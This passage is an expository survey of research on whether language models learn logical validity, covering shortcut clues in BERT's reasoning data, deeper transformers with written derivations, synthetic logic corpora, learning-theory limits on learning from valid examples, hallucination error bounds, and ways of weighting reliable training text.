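Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, checked whether such models had learned the rules of logic. Each problem gives some facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart and cautious, sad") and a query ("Alice is sad"), and the model must predict whether the facts and rules prove the query. Problems use up to 30 adjectives and need up to six steps of reasoning.

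Zhang and colleagues generated problems in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and then works out what they prove. The "answers first" method decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules consistent with those choices. Either method can produce every possible problem, so a model that applied the rules would do well on both sets. The researchers trained BERT, an older language model from Google, on each set separately.

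| Trained on | Tested on | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 66.9% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on both sets together gave near-perfect scores on both. But when Zhang and colleagues changed the "answers first" method slightly, so that more queries had several possible proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

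The network was large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand parameters with which BERT solves every problem of up to ten steps, but training did not produce such parameters.

They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. This may be too strong for the model trained on "rules first" problems, which was almost always right about short proofs in the other set. It may have learned a procedure that works for a few steps and relied on clues for longer proofs. The other model often failed on problems with a single step, so it probably had not learned the rules at all.

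### How the number of rules gives away the answer

A small example shows where the clues come from. Suppose the only fact is that Alice is happy, the query is whether she is kind, and the only other adjective is "brave". These three adjectives allow six rules of the form "if X, then Y". With one rule, the query is provable only if that rule is "if happy, then kind". With two rules, it is also provable if they are "if happy, then brave" and "if brave, then kind".

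| Number of rules | Possible sets of rules | Sets that prove "kind" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If problems with one to five rules are equally common, someone who answers "provable" whenever a problem has three or more rules is right 79% of the time without reading the rules.

This happens because adding a rule can make more queries provable, but never fewer. The number of rules is therefore a clue to whether a query is provable in almost any collection of such problems, unless its designers deliberately prevent it. In Zhang and colleagues' "rules first" set, 49.9% of the queries were provable in problems with 38 rules and 92.7% in problems with 80.

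To test whether BERT used this clue, they built a balanced set in which half the queries were provable at every number of rules up to 80. The model trained on the original set scored 88.3% on six-step problems from the balanced set, down from 95.5%. A model trained on the balanced set did better on six-step "answers first" problems, scoring 68.1% instead of 57.3%, but it was still far from reliable.

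Removing all of them is impractical. If a share p of the problems with some feature are provable, and p is above one half, balancing them means discarding provable problems until the two answers are equally common. Only a fraction 2(1 − p) of the problems survives, so the designer has to generate

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many. In the "rules first" set, 90.8% of the problems with 15 facts were provable, so k is about 5.5. Among those whose rules also had a certain average length, the share was 97.5% and k was 20. Adding the condition that there are exactly 58 rules raised the share to 99.1% and k to about 56. Each combination of features is a further clue, and some combinations are too complex for anyone to identify in advance.

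### What more layers change

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, returned to these problems with better training methods. They compared implicit reasoning, in which the model answers immediately, with explicit reasoning, in which it first writes out each fact it derives. Their models were tiny; the basic version had eight layers and about 2 million parameters. The models were trained only on "rules first" problems of up to six steps.

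They made three main changes. First, they paired training problems with near-copies that had the opposite answer. A program might remove a rule that the proof needed and add a useless rule with the same conclusion, so the number of rules stayed the same. The pairing cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation between the answer and another clue, how often the query appears as the conclusion of a rule, only fell from 0.49 to 0.13.

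Second, they let the model use the whole problem when processing each part of it, whereas an ordinary language model uses only the text up to that point. Third, they trained the same model to give immediate answers and to write derivations, without letting either output directly influence the other. The idea was that learning to write the steps would also shape the model's immediate answers.

An eight-layer model with none of the three changes answered 87.9% of new "rules first" problems correctly. Adding only the paired problems lowered accuracy to 55.7%. Most of the original score seems to have come from the clues, and without them this model learned almost nothing. With all three changes, accuracy was 98.4% on "rules first" problems and 85.7% on "answers first" problems, where the original model scored 56.8%.

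Adding layers raised the score on "answers first" problems further.

| Layers | Up to 6 steps, immediate | Up to 6 steps, written | 7 to 12 steps, immediate | 7 to 12 steps, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

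For proofs no longer than those in training, deep models did as well without written steps as with them, even though the test problems came from the other method. This is much better evidence of rule-following than BERT's scores. On longer proofs, deep models still did worse without written steps, and one with 96 layers did worse than one with 64.

Extra layers helped only when training included written derivations. Without them, accuracy on the shorter "answers first" problems was 65.6% with eight layers and 61.6% with 32. None of the wider models exceeded 93% accuracy.

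Layers matter because a network applies them in order, and each can carry a derivation forward by about one step. A six-step proof should therefore need roughly six layers, but networks needed 48 before their immediate answers stayed within one percentage point of written ones at every proof length. Training apparently finds a solution that uses many more layers than the one Zhang and colleagues built by hand. A network that applied a single layer eight times did better than one with eight separate layers (95.9% against 89.1%), perhaps because repeating a layer resembles repeating a rule.

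Written steps did not prevent errors when the problems were both longer and larger. On problems with 7 to 12 steps and up to 60 statements instead of 30, the 128-layer model scored 83.0% with written steps and 78.0% without. A rule applies the same way however many other statements there are, so these errors suggest that even the best model had learned an approximation that becomes less accurate outside its training range. The models also received labels that ordinary text lacks, which marked each token as part of a fact, a premise or a conclusion.

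Vompa and Tammet also gave the problems to general-purpose open models with about 30 billion parameters. On "answers first" problems with two or more steps, the models did no better than guessing when they answered immediately. Qwen3-30B, one of these models, was right more than 90% of the time when it wrote out its steps. It had evidently learned from the usual training to carry out a derivation in writing, but not to do the same work before it started writing.

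### Building a corpus from formal logic

The problems about Alice use only one kind of rule. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) built a broader corpus to train existing language models further.

Their program first generates a derivation in symbols, with one to eight steps. It uses about 50 rules, including the axioms of first-order logic, which they treat as the basic rules of deduction. By Gödel's completeness theorem, chains of these basic rules can reproduce any valid deduction, so a model that masters them can in principle make all the others. In practice, models have trouble with long chains, so the corpus also includes common derived rules, such as inferring "if not G then not F" from "if F then G".

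The program then turns each formula into English. It picks one of many templates, such as "if F, then G" or "F leads to G", and fills it with random content from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. The model receives the resulting facts and a hypothesis, and must write the steps that prove or disprove it.

The content is arbitrary because a few sensible examples fit many different rules. If every example of "F; if F then G; therefore G" is about the Earth, the data also fit a rule that the step works only for sentences about the Earth. People would dismiss this rule as absurd, but a model that learns only from examples may not. Random content also makes plausibility useless for guessing the answer, which matters because plausibility heavily distorts models' judgements of syllogisms.

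Each problem also comes with up to 20 distractors, which are facts that look relevant but don't support the conclusion. If a proof uses the rule "if the lamp is blue and the rope is short, the barn is open", a distractor might state only "the lamp is blue". In preliminary experiments, models often drew the conclusion anyway, because they had seen examples of correct steps but none showing when a step is not allowed.

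### Gains on other tests

Morishita and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on 100,000 of these problems and tested it on 31 benchmarks by other researchers. They left out tests made from synthetic logic corpora, because models often learn superficial clues in such corpora. The table shows average scores by type of test, with results for two earlier corpora, one by Clark and colleagues (2020) and Morishita's own (2023).

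| Type of test | Before | 2020 corpus | 2023 corpus | 2024 corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 63.3 |
| Programming | 46.2 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Inference from everyday sentences | 73.7 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| Other, mostly knowledge | 67.7 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 68.5 |

The largest gain on a single logic test was about 30 points. The model also improved from 84.0 to 95.7 on a test of abduction, which means guessing a missing premise that would explain a conclusion. The training problems contained only deduction, so this gain is hard to attribute to clues in the corpus. The benefit of additional training also depended on its content. A fourth corpus, with only two rules and a small vocabulary, raised the average logic score by only 0.3 points.

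Some of the improvement may come from learning the form of the answers. On a broad set of difficult tasks called BBH, the score with written reasoning rose from 50.1 to 60.8 when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only from 82.1 to 83.6 when it contained three. Before this training, the model could evidently do many of these tasks once it had seen what an answer should look like.

The paper calls each of its design principles indispensable, but the results support some more than others. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the average logic score was 52.2 after training on the full corpus, 49.9 without distractors, and 50.4 with only two rules. Cutting the vocabulary from 100,000 words to 100 left the score at 52.2, so the larger vocabulary did not make the model better at logic. Arbitrary content may still be necessary, since even 100 words allow many random combinations.

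Morishita and colleagues used a training method that penalises large departures from the model's original parameters. Without this penalty, the model did worse on the benchmarks than it had before any logic training, presumably because invented facts had displaced real ones.

### Logic before language

Other researchers train models on formal data before any ordinary text. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on the output of simple algorithms, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists and lists with duplicates removed. Adding 0.1% to 0.3% more tokens of this kind improved later training on English, computer code and informal mathematics. A model prepared this way reached the same loss on English text with 55% of the usual data.

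Shuffling the sequences removed the benefit in small-scale tests, so the models were learning from the patterns and not just from extra training. But sorting a list is not deduction, and a lower loss on English could come from better handling of long passages.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, trained a model on actual derivations. Their program starts with a conclusion and works backwards through a library of 247 rules, 121 of them from first-order logic, to find premises that would yield it. The model is given the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and predicts the next step. They trained it on about 2.5 billion tokens of this, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

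On 17 elementary tasks in areas such as word forms and reading comprehension, the model that started with logic scored 87.4% on average, compared with 80.3% for the one that started with brackets and 77.3% for the one that started directly with web pages. The logic model kept this advantage even after training on 40 times as much ordinary text as logic. But the logic and bracket models did equally well at predicting web text, both about 1% better than the model that started with web pages.

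The models had only 254 million parameters, and each full result comes from one training run. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one of the specially prepared models reached 80%, which may favour those models over the ordinary one. The experiment shows that derivations can be good preparation for learning a language, but it did not test reasoning in English, so it does not show that the model reasons better afterwards.

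### Valid steps and well-founded statements

A model can produce a valid derivation on request without treating logical statements as better founded than other text. A model that did treat them that way might, for example, give less weight to a claim because the argument for it is invalid, even when nobody has asked about the argument.

All of these experiments test how a model handles a task, and their training gives little reason to expect the second ability. Most lines in Morishita and colleagues' derivations are invented statements, such as "the barn is open", which follow from other invented statements but are not valid formulas. The training makes "the barn is open" more likely after premises that entail it, but gives the model no reason to treat it as true elsewhere. The losses of real knowledge suggest that, without a safeguard, the model did not keep these inventions separate from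 facts.

Cheng and colleagues' method makes a direct effect on belief even less likely. Before training the model on English, they discard everything it has stored about individual logical symbols and keep only the inner layers. Those layers may help the model track how the parts of a sentence relate, but they contain no link between the English word "or" and the symbol ∨.

Checking the training data for errors does not teach a model to tell valid statements from nonsense either. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026) generates symbolic problems for pretraining and uses external solvers to ensure the answers are correct. The resulting data contains fewer mistakes, but the model still processes a verified answer as a string of tokens like any other. Later training on ordinary web pages still rewards the model for predicting the fallacies they contain.

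Prior training in logic could still have an indirect effect. A model that has already learned the correct rule might need less new information to learn correct solutions than to learn a coherent set of errors. It would then prefer correct solutions, which Krestnikov's models mostly did not. One could test this by training two models on the same contradictory corpus, after giving only one of them practice in derivations, and comparing the probability each assigns to the correct answers. None of these studies made that comparison.

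## Can validity be learned from valid examples alone?

A learner can produce new valid statements after seeing only valid examples, but in general it can't work out from them which statements are invalid. Both results come from learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what any learning procedure could achieve, however powerful the computer. Their assumptions only partly fit logic.

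### Naming the language

In 1967 Mark Gold described language learning as a game. A language here is any set of strings, such as the sentences of English or the valid formulas of first-order logic. The learner has a numbered list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. An adversary reveals the target's strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal every one. After each string the learner guesses a candidate, without being told whether the guess is right. If its guesses are all correct from some point on, it has identified the target in the limit.

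Suppose numbers stand in for sentences, and the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. A learner that has seen 12, 18 and 30 guesses the multiples of 6, because 6 is their greatest common divisor. If the target is the multiples of 2, then 2 itself must appear eventually, and from then on the guess is always right. But the learner can never tell that its guess is final, because the next number could be 7, which would change the guess to the multiples of 1.

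In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which lists of candidate languages can be learned from valid examples alone. Each language on the list needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside that language fully contains. For the multiples of 6, the number 6 is a tell-tale, because any candidate that contains 6 also contains all its multiples. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that the learner also needs a way to find the tell-tales.

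Identification fails if the list is slightly different. Suppose the candidates are the set of all multiples of 3, positive and negative, and the sets of multiples of 3 from 0 upwards, from −3 upwards, from −6 upwards and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use progressions like these to show how an adversary can defeat any learner. The adversary reveals 0, 3, 6 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". The learner must eventually guess this, because it could be the target. The adversary then reveals −3 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −3 upwards", then reveals −6, and so on. Every multiple of 3 eventually appears, so the target is the full set, and the learner guesses wrong infinitely often. The full set has no tell-tale, because any finite selection from it has a lowest number, and the multiples of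 3 from that number upwards contain the whole selection.

Examples can't rule out a guess that contains the whole target plus other things, because an example only refutes guesses that leave it out. In the same way, no valid argument can refute the hypothesis that all arguments are valid.

### Producing new strings is easier

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task from naming the language to producing new strings from it. Their learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the target and hasn't appeared in the examples. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection that fits in a numbered list, even an infinite one. With the multiples of 3, the learner can add 3 to the largest number so far. The result belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, so the learner never has to determine how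 far down the target goes.

For other lists, producing strings from the first candidate that fits the examples can fail, because the learner never abandons a candidate that is too large, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead goes through the list and keeps a candidate only if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that fits. It then produces a string from the last candidate it kept. The examples eventually refute every candidate listed before the target that doesn't contain it, so the algorithm keeps the target. Any candidate it keeps from later in the list lies inside the target, so strings from that candidate are also correct. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines this argument.

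A successful generator may cover very little of the language. A program that prints "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on counts as a successful generator of English. In logic, a program could write ∀x (F₁x ∨ ¬F₁x), then ∀x (F₂x ∨ ¬F₂x), and so on. Every formula would be new and valid, but the program could not recognise a valid formula of any other form. That generation is possible is therefore weak evidence that a learner can acquire the concept of validity.

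### Why detecting errors takes negative examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a learner could at least detect errors. Their detector receives correct strings from the target and can check whether a language model could output a given string. It must eventually determine whether all the model's possible outputs belong to the target. They proved that, with correct examples only, this is possible for exactly those collections for which identification is possible.

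One half of the proof builds a detector from an identifier. The detector takes the identifier's current guess of the language and searches a growing list of strings for one that the model produces but the guessed language doesn't contain. Once the guess is right, any such string is a real error.

The other half turns a detector into an identifier. The learner discards every candidate that the examples refute, which leaves those that contain the whole target. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if the candidate were a language model. The detector eventually reports any candidate that contains strings outside the target. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes both tests.

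Karbasi and colleagues use the multiples of a number to illustrate the difficulty, and claim that no detector exists for them. This must be a mistake, because the greatest common divisor of the examples identifies these languages, so the first half of their own proof supplies a detector. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

Negative examples, meaning strings labeled "incorrect", make detection possible for every countable collection. The adversary now has to reveal every string with the right label. The detector waits for a string labeled "incorrect" that the model produces. Such a string eventually appears if the model makes errors and never appears otherwise, so there are no false alarms. Labels also solve Gold's problem, because a candidate that is too large contains some string that will appear labeled "incorrect".

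It is a strong assumption that every possible error will appear. Until the relevant one does, the detector wrongly reports that the model makes no errors. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs in practice and what happens if some labels are wrong. They conclude that expert feedback is essential, but the theorem only rules out learning from correct examples with no other information. Other kinds of information might also work.

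Negative examples also help only with the distinction they mark. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han et al., 2026) studies a generator that can ask a proof checker about any string but must learn from examples which valid statements are worth proving. The checker lets the generator avoid every invalid output. But the checker never labels a valid statement as worthless, so it doesn't widen the range of cases in which the generator can learn to produce all the valuable statements and nothing else.

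### When some of the examples are wrong

Real training text contains errors, but the results so far assume that it has none. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) allows the adversary to insert wrong strings and leave out correct ones. It proves that generation remains possible for all countable collections if and only if the share of wrong strings tends to zero. The total number of errors can still be infinite. For example, errors at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on make up 10% of the first 100 examples but only 0.1% of the first million.

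A learner can't check at any finite stage whether the share will tend to zero, so the algorithm gives each candidate a priority and lowers it whenever too many examples fall outside that candidate. It lowers the target's priority only finitely many times, but a bad candidate's infinitely often. It then produces strings that the highest-priority candidates have in common.

If the share of errors stays above zero, success depends on how much the candidates overlap. Suppose half the text follows the correct truth table for "if P then Q" and the other half follows the table for "P if and only if Q". A learner that can't tell which table is right can still answer correctly for the three combinations of truth values on which they agree. Krestnikov's coherent errors leave no overlap, because the false rule gives a different solution from the correct one, so any solution the learner produces could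 be wrong. Web text presumably contains a fairly steady share of errors, so the guarantee for vanishing noise doesn't cover it.

Errors do more damage when the generator has to cover a substantial part of the target. Mehrotra and colleagues found that with finitely many errors, a generator can still cover at least an eighth of any target in a countable collection. With infinitely many errors, for some collections it can't guarantee that it will cover any positive fraction, even if the share of errors tends to zero. Broad coverage becomes possible again if the adversary can't present hard examples much earlier than easy ones. Mehrotra and colleagues compare this to training models on easier material first.

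A deadline also makes generation more sensitive to errors. In *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, Li and Zhang (2026) required the output to be correct after a fixed number of examples, whatever their order. For one collection, this is possible with clean data but impossible with a single wrong string. If a collection allows it with one wrong string, it also allows it with any larger finite number. The collection that fails with one wrong string must be uncountable, because every target in a countable collection has such a deadline once the number of errors is fixed. The result therefore has little bearing on the collections in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem.

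### From "is it valid?" to a rate of error

Results about the limit don't show how often a model makes mistakes after a given amount of training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on the error rate of a pretrained model. They call an output "valid" if it is acceptable, whatever its logical form, so true statements and "I don't know" both count. They assume the training text contains no errors.

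They relate the production of statements to a test that asks of each statement, "Is it valid?" Half the statements in the test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities supply the answers. If there are |E| possible errors, a statement counts as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The bound is

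err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that the model produces an error.
- err_iiv is the share of wrong answers in the "is it valid?" test.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of acceptable statements and of possible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution that those statements make up.

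Suppose the text states the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often. There are 1,000 correct statements and 364,000 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is 0.0027. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and, for each of the other 200 people, gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each of those statements has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the model rejects them all. Correct statements make up half of the test, and the model misclassifies a fifth of them, so err_iiv is 0.1. The statements it accepts have a total probability of 0.8 both in the model and in the text, so δ is zero. The bound is 0.2 − 0.0027, or 19.7%. The actual error rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses a date 20% of the time and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong.

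The proof adds up two kinds of error. Each wrong statement the model accepts has probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all possible errors, they make up at least a tenth of its output. Each correct statement it rejects has probability at most 1/|E|, so together these make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. Everything else it rejects is an error. The total probability of the rejected statements differs from their share of the training text by δ, which gives the last term.

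A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" about the 200 people. In the example, it would give all its probability to statements it accepts, although those make up only 80% of the text. So δ would be 0.2, and the bound would fall below zero. But next-token training discourages this, because when δ is not zero, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together can lower the loss. Training therefore tends to bring δ close to zero. On this account, a pretrained model makes such errors because it fits its text well.

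Kalai and colleagues also estimate the error rate for arbitrary facts from the share that appear only once in training. They say that if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% wrong. Their full theorem gives a lower minimum because it subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, which shrinks slowly as the number of training examples N grows. In the birthday example, the minimum error rate for a perfectly calibrated model is about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

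Because the bound holds for error-free training text, even perfect data would not prevent errors. But the bound doesn't address how a model could tell true statements from false ones when its training text contains both. Kalai and colleagues treat copied misconceptions as a separate cause of error. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the documents can produce. Under that definition, a common misconception would count as a fact. The main analysis also leaves out nonsense, which recent models rarely produce, though Kalai and colleagues note that the bound still holds if nonsense counts as an error.

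Unlike a question about a birthday, a question of logic may have only two possible answers, "valid" and "not valid". There are then as many wrong answers as right ones, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is never above zero. Kalai and colleagues give another bound for multiple-choice questions. With two options, a model's error rate is at least the lowest error rate that any model of the same design could achieve on the "is it valid?" test. They apply this bound to an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it is wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind".

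The other difference is that a short rule can settle many questions of logic, whereas no rule predicts a stranger's birthday. If a network can represent the rule, the lowest achievable error rate is zero. Training may not reach zero, and it didn't in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Most tests reward a model for guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. They argue that this helps explain why confident errors remain after post-training.

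Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. (The paper says two, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6.

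Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few specialised hallucination tests would have little influence as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. The rule would not teach a model which statements are correct, and it works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. But it suits logic well, because a program that can answer "I don't know" can avoid all errors by answering "valid" only when it has found a proof and "not valid" only when it has found a countermodel. Without that option, a program with a fixed time limit will inevitably get some formulas wrong.

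### What carries over to logic

Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that the learner can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate set. No program can do this for the set of valid first-order formulas, because first-order validity is undecidable. Their algorithm therefore can't run on a list of candidates that includes this set.

Generation is still possible without such questions. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that a program can generate from a single fixed language exactly when a program can list some infinite part of that language. The valid formulas meet this condition, since a program can list all of them. But in some collections every language has its own generator and no single program works for all of them, so this result doesn't replace Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem.

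The result on negative examples is harder to apply because it requires every invalid formula to appear eventually with the right label, and no program can list all and only the invalid formulas. Any automatic source of labels will therefore omit some of them, and a detector that relies on it may never detect certain errors.

Both difficulties disappear if the strings are complete proofs instead of single formulas, because a proof checker can decide whether a proof follows a given set of rules. Proofs can also make identification easier. Suppose the examples are formulas without proofs, and the candidates are the set of all valid formulas and, for each number n, the set of valid formulas with a proof of at most n symbols. As with the multiples of 3, any finite set of examples fits one of the smaller candidates, so the full set has no tell-tale.

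Now suppose the examples are proofs in which each line names the rule that justifies it, and each candidate is the set of proofs that use some finite set of rules. The learner can guess the set of rules it has seen so far. Once every rule has appeared, its guess is right and stays right, so it needs no negative examples. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes a related result, that languages too complex to identify in Gold's game become identifiable if each string comes with a record of the computation that accepts it. This fits Vompa and Tammet's experiments, in which deeper networks did better only if training included written derivations.

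Ordinary text rarely includes the rules behind its arguments, and some of those arguments are fallacies. A learner that adopted every rule it saw would also adopt the one behind the pope argument. It would need a way to discount that rule, such as labels marking invalid arguments or evidence that the rule appears mainly in unreliable text.

The theorems also place no limit on how many examples the learner needs, so learning that is possible in theory may require far more text than exists. Whether learning is impossible depends on the list of candidate sets. If there are only two, the valid arguments and the same arguments plus the pope fallacy, the learner can guess the smaller set until it sees the fallacy. With correct examples its guess will eventually be right, though no fixed number of examples can prove that it is. A real network might likewise learn the correct rules from valid examples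 if it favours small sets of simple rules, but experiments would have to show whether networks do this.

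## Can filtering, repetition and source labels give reliable text more weight?

Developers can give reliable text more weight by training on it more often, removing other text, or labelling each document with its source. Filtering and repetition require a person or program to identify the reliable text first, and the usual quality filters don't check whether a page is true. With labels, a model can partly learn which sources agree with the rest of its training text, though this too can favour sources that repeat a popular error.

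### A weight for each document

Ordinary next-token training counts every token equally. A weighted version of the loss gives each document d a weight w_d:

L = −(1/W) Σ_d w_d Σ_t log q(x_{d,t} | x_{d,1} … x_{d,t−1}).

The inner sum runs over the document's tokens, and W is the total weight of all tokens in the corpus. If every weight is 1, this is the usual cross-entropy loss. A weight of 0 filters the document out. A weight of 3 has the same effect on the loss as including three copies, and five documents with a weight of 0.2 count as much as one with a weight of 1.

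When the preceding text is the same, the best probability for an answer is now its share of the total weight instead of its share of the documents. Suppose 100 documents include an answer to the question "Can every bird fly?" Ten are field guides, and the answer is "No" in nine of them. The other 90 are web pages, and the answer is "No" in only 27 of them.

| Weight of each guide | Weight of each web page | Best probability for "No" |
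|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 1 | 51% |
| 20 | 1 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 51% |
| 1 | 0 | 90% |

If the developer repeats each guide five times, "No" becomes more probable than "Yes", and a system that always picks the most probable answer switches from the wrong answer to the right one. But the guide that wrongly says "Yes" also counts five times, so "Yes" still has a tenth of the probability even if the developer removes the web pages.

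These figures assume that the model can't tell a guide from a web page. If it can, the best probability for "No" is 90% in a guide and 30% on a web page, and repeating the guides changes neither figure. The weight given to each source then matters mainly for prompts that look like neither, such as a user's bare question, where the model has to generalise from both.

Repetition also has effects that the formula leaves out. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When tested directly, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The models also answered questions like "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed program used their answers to choose a capital from eight cities. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4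 percentage points more often than it did after matched training on true statements. Truthful statements added later restored the models' direct answers but not the program's choices.

Varied documents seem to work better than copies. *Believe It or Not* kept the number of documents about an invented fact at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but greatly improved its use of the fact in indirect ones. A developer who wants a model to reason with a true statement should therefore probably add new texts about it rather than repeat existing ones.

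Further training on accurate text can also make a model lose other knowledge. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on true statements about capitals, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by about four percentage points. They attribute most of the loss to forgetting, which is common when developers continue training a model on new material.

### Who or what sets the weights

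A person can set the weights by choosing sources, but nobody can read billions of web pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual alternative. Developers train a classifier to distinguish documents they consider high quality from ordinary web text, then use it to score every page and keep the fraction that most resembles the high-quality set. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps the top 10%, which gives those pages a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

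The choice of example documents therefore determines what counts as quality. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses two classifiers. One was trained on examples of instructions and on high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the other on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as highly educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025) instead trained models on candidate texts and used those that improved performance as examples for its classifier.

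None of these methods compares a page's statements with the facts. Reddit votes, a model's ratings and test results probably favour accuracy to some extent, but a clear, friendly page defending the false claim that every bird can fly might also do well. If a language model supplies the ratings, the filter can also favour pages that repeat the model's own misconceptions.

Some filters select pages for their educational value. A language model such as Llama-3-70B rates sample pages, typically from 0 to 5, and a smaller classifier is trained to reproduce the ratings. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examined this kind of filter and found that rephrasing a text in the style of Wikipedia could raise its score enough to get it into the training data. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) looked at the pages whose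 ranking changed most from one classifier to another and found that the classifiers prioritised different features, including grammar, symbols and the quality of the content.

Filters improve models. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, models trained on pages chosen by a classifier outperformed models trained on pages cleaned with simple rules. But better test scores don't show that a filter selects for truth, because educational pages may help simply by covering the subjects in the tests. A more direct experiment would compare the filter's scores for pairs of pages that differ only in one statement, which is true on one page and false on the other.

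### Low-quality text and a marker for the rest

A source label adds text before each document without changing the weights. If every field guide begins with "field guide", the best probability for "No" after that label is 90%, and the web pages can stay in the corpus.

Labels can also affect how much a model remembers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, which gave details such as each person's birthday, university and employer. Useful biographies supplied an eighth of the tokens, and each useful fact appeared at least 100 times. The rest came from "junk" biographies of people drawn from a separate pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared. The table compares how many useful facts the models could store with how many they could store when each fact appeared 100 times and there was no junk.

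| Other seven eighths of the text | Marker on useful text | Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | No | 100 | As low as 5% |
| Junk | No | 300 | 33% |
| Junk | No | 1,000 | 77% |
| Junk | Yes | 100 | 50% |
| Junk | Yes | 300 | 100% |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people | No | 100 | 100% |

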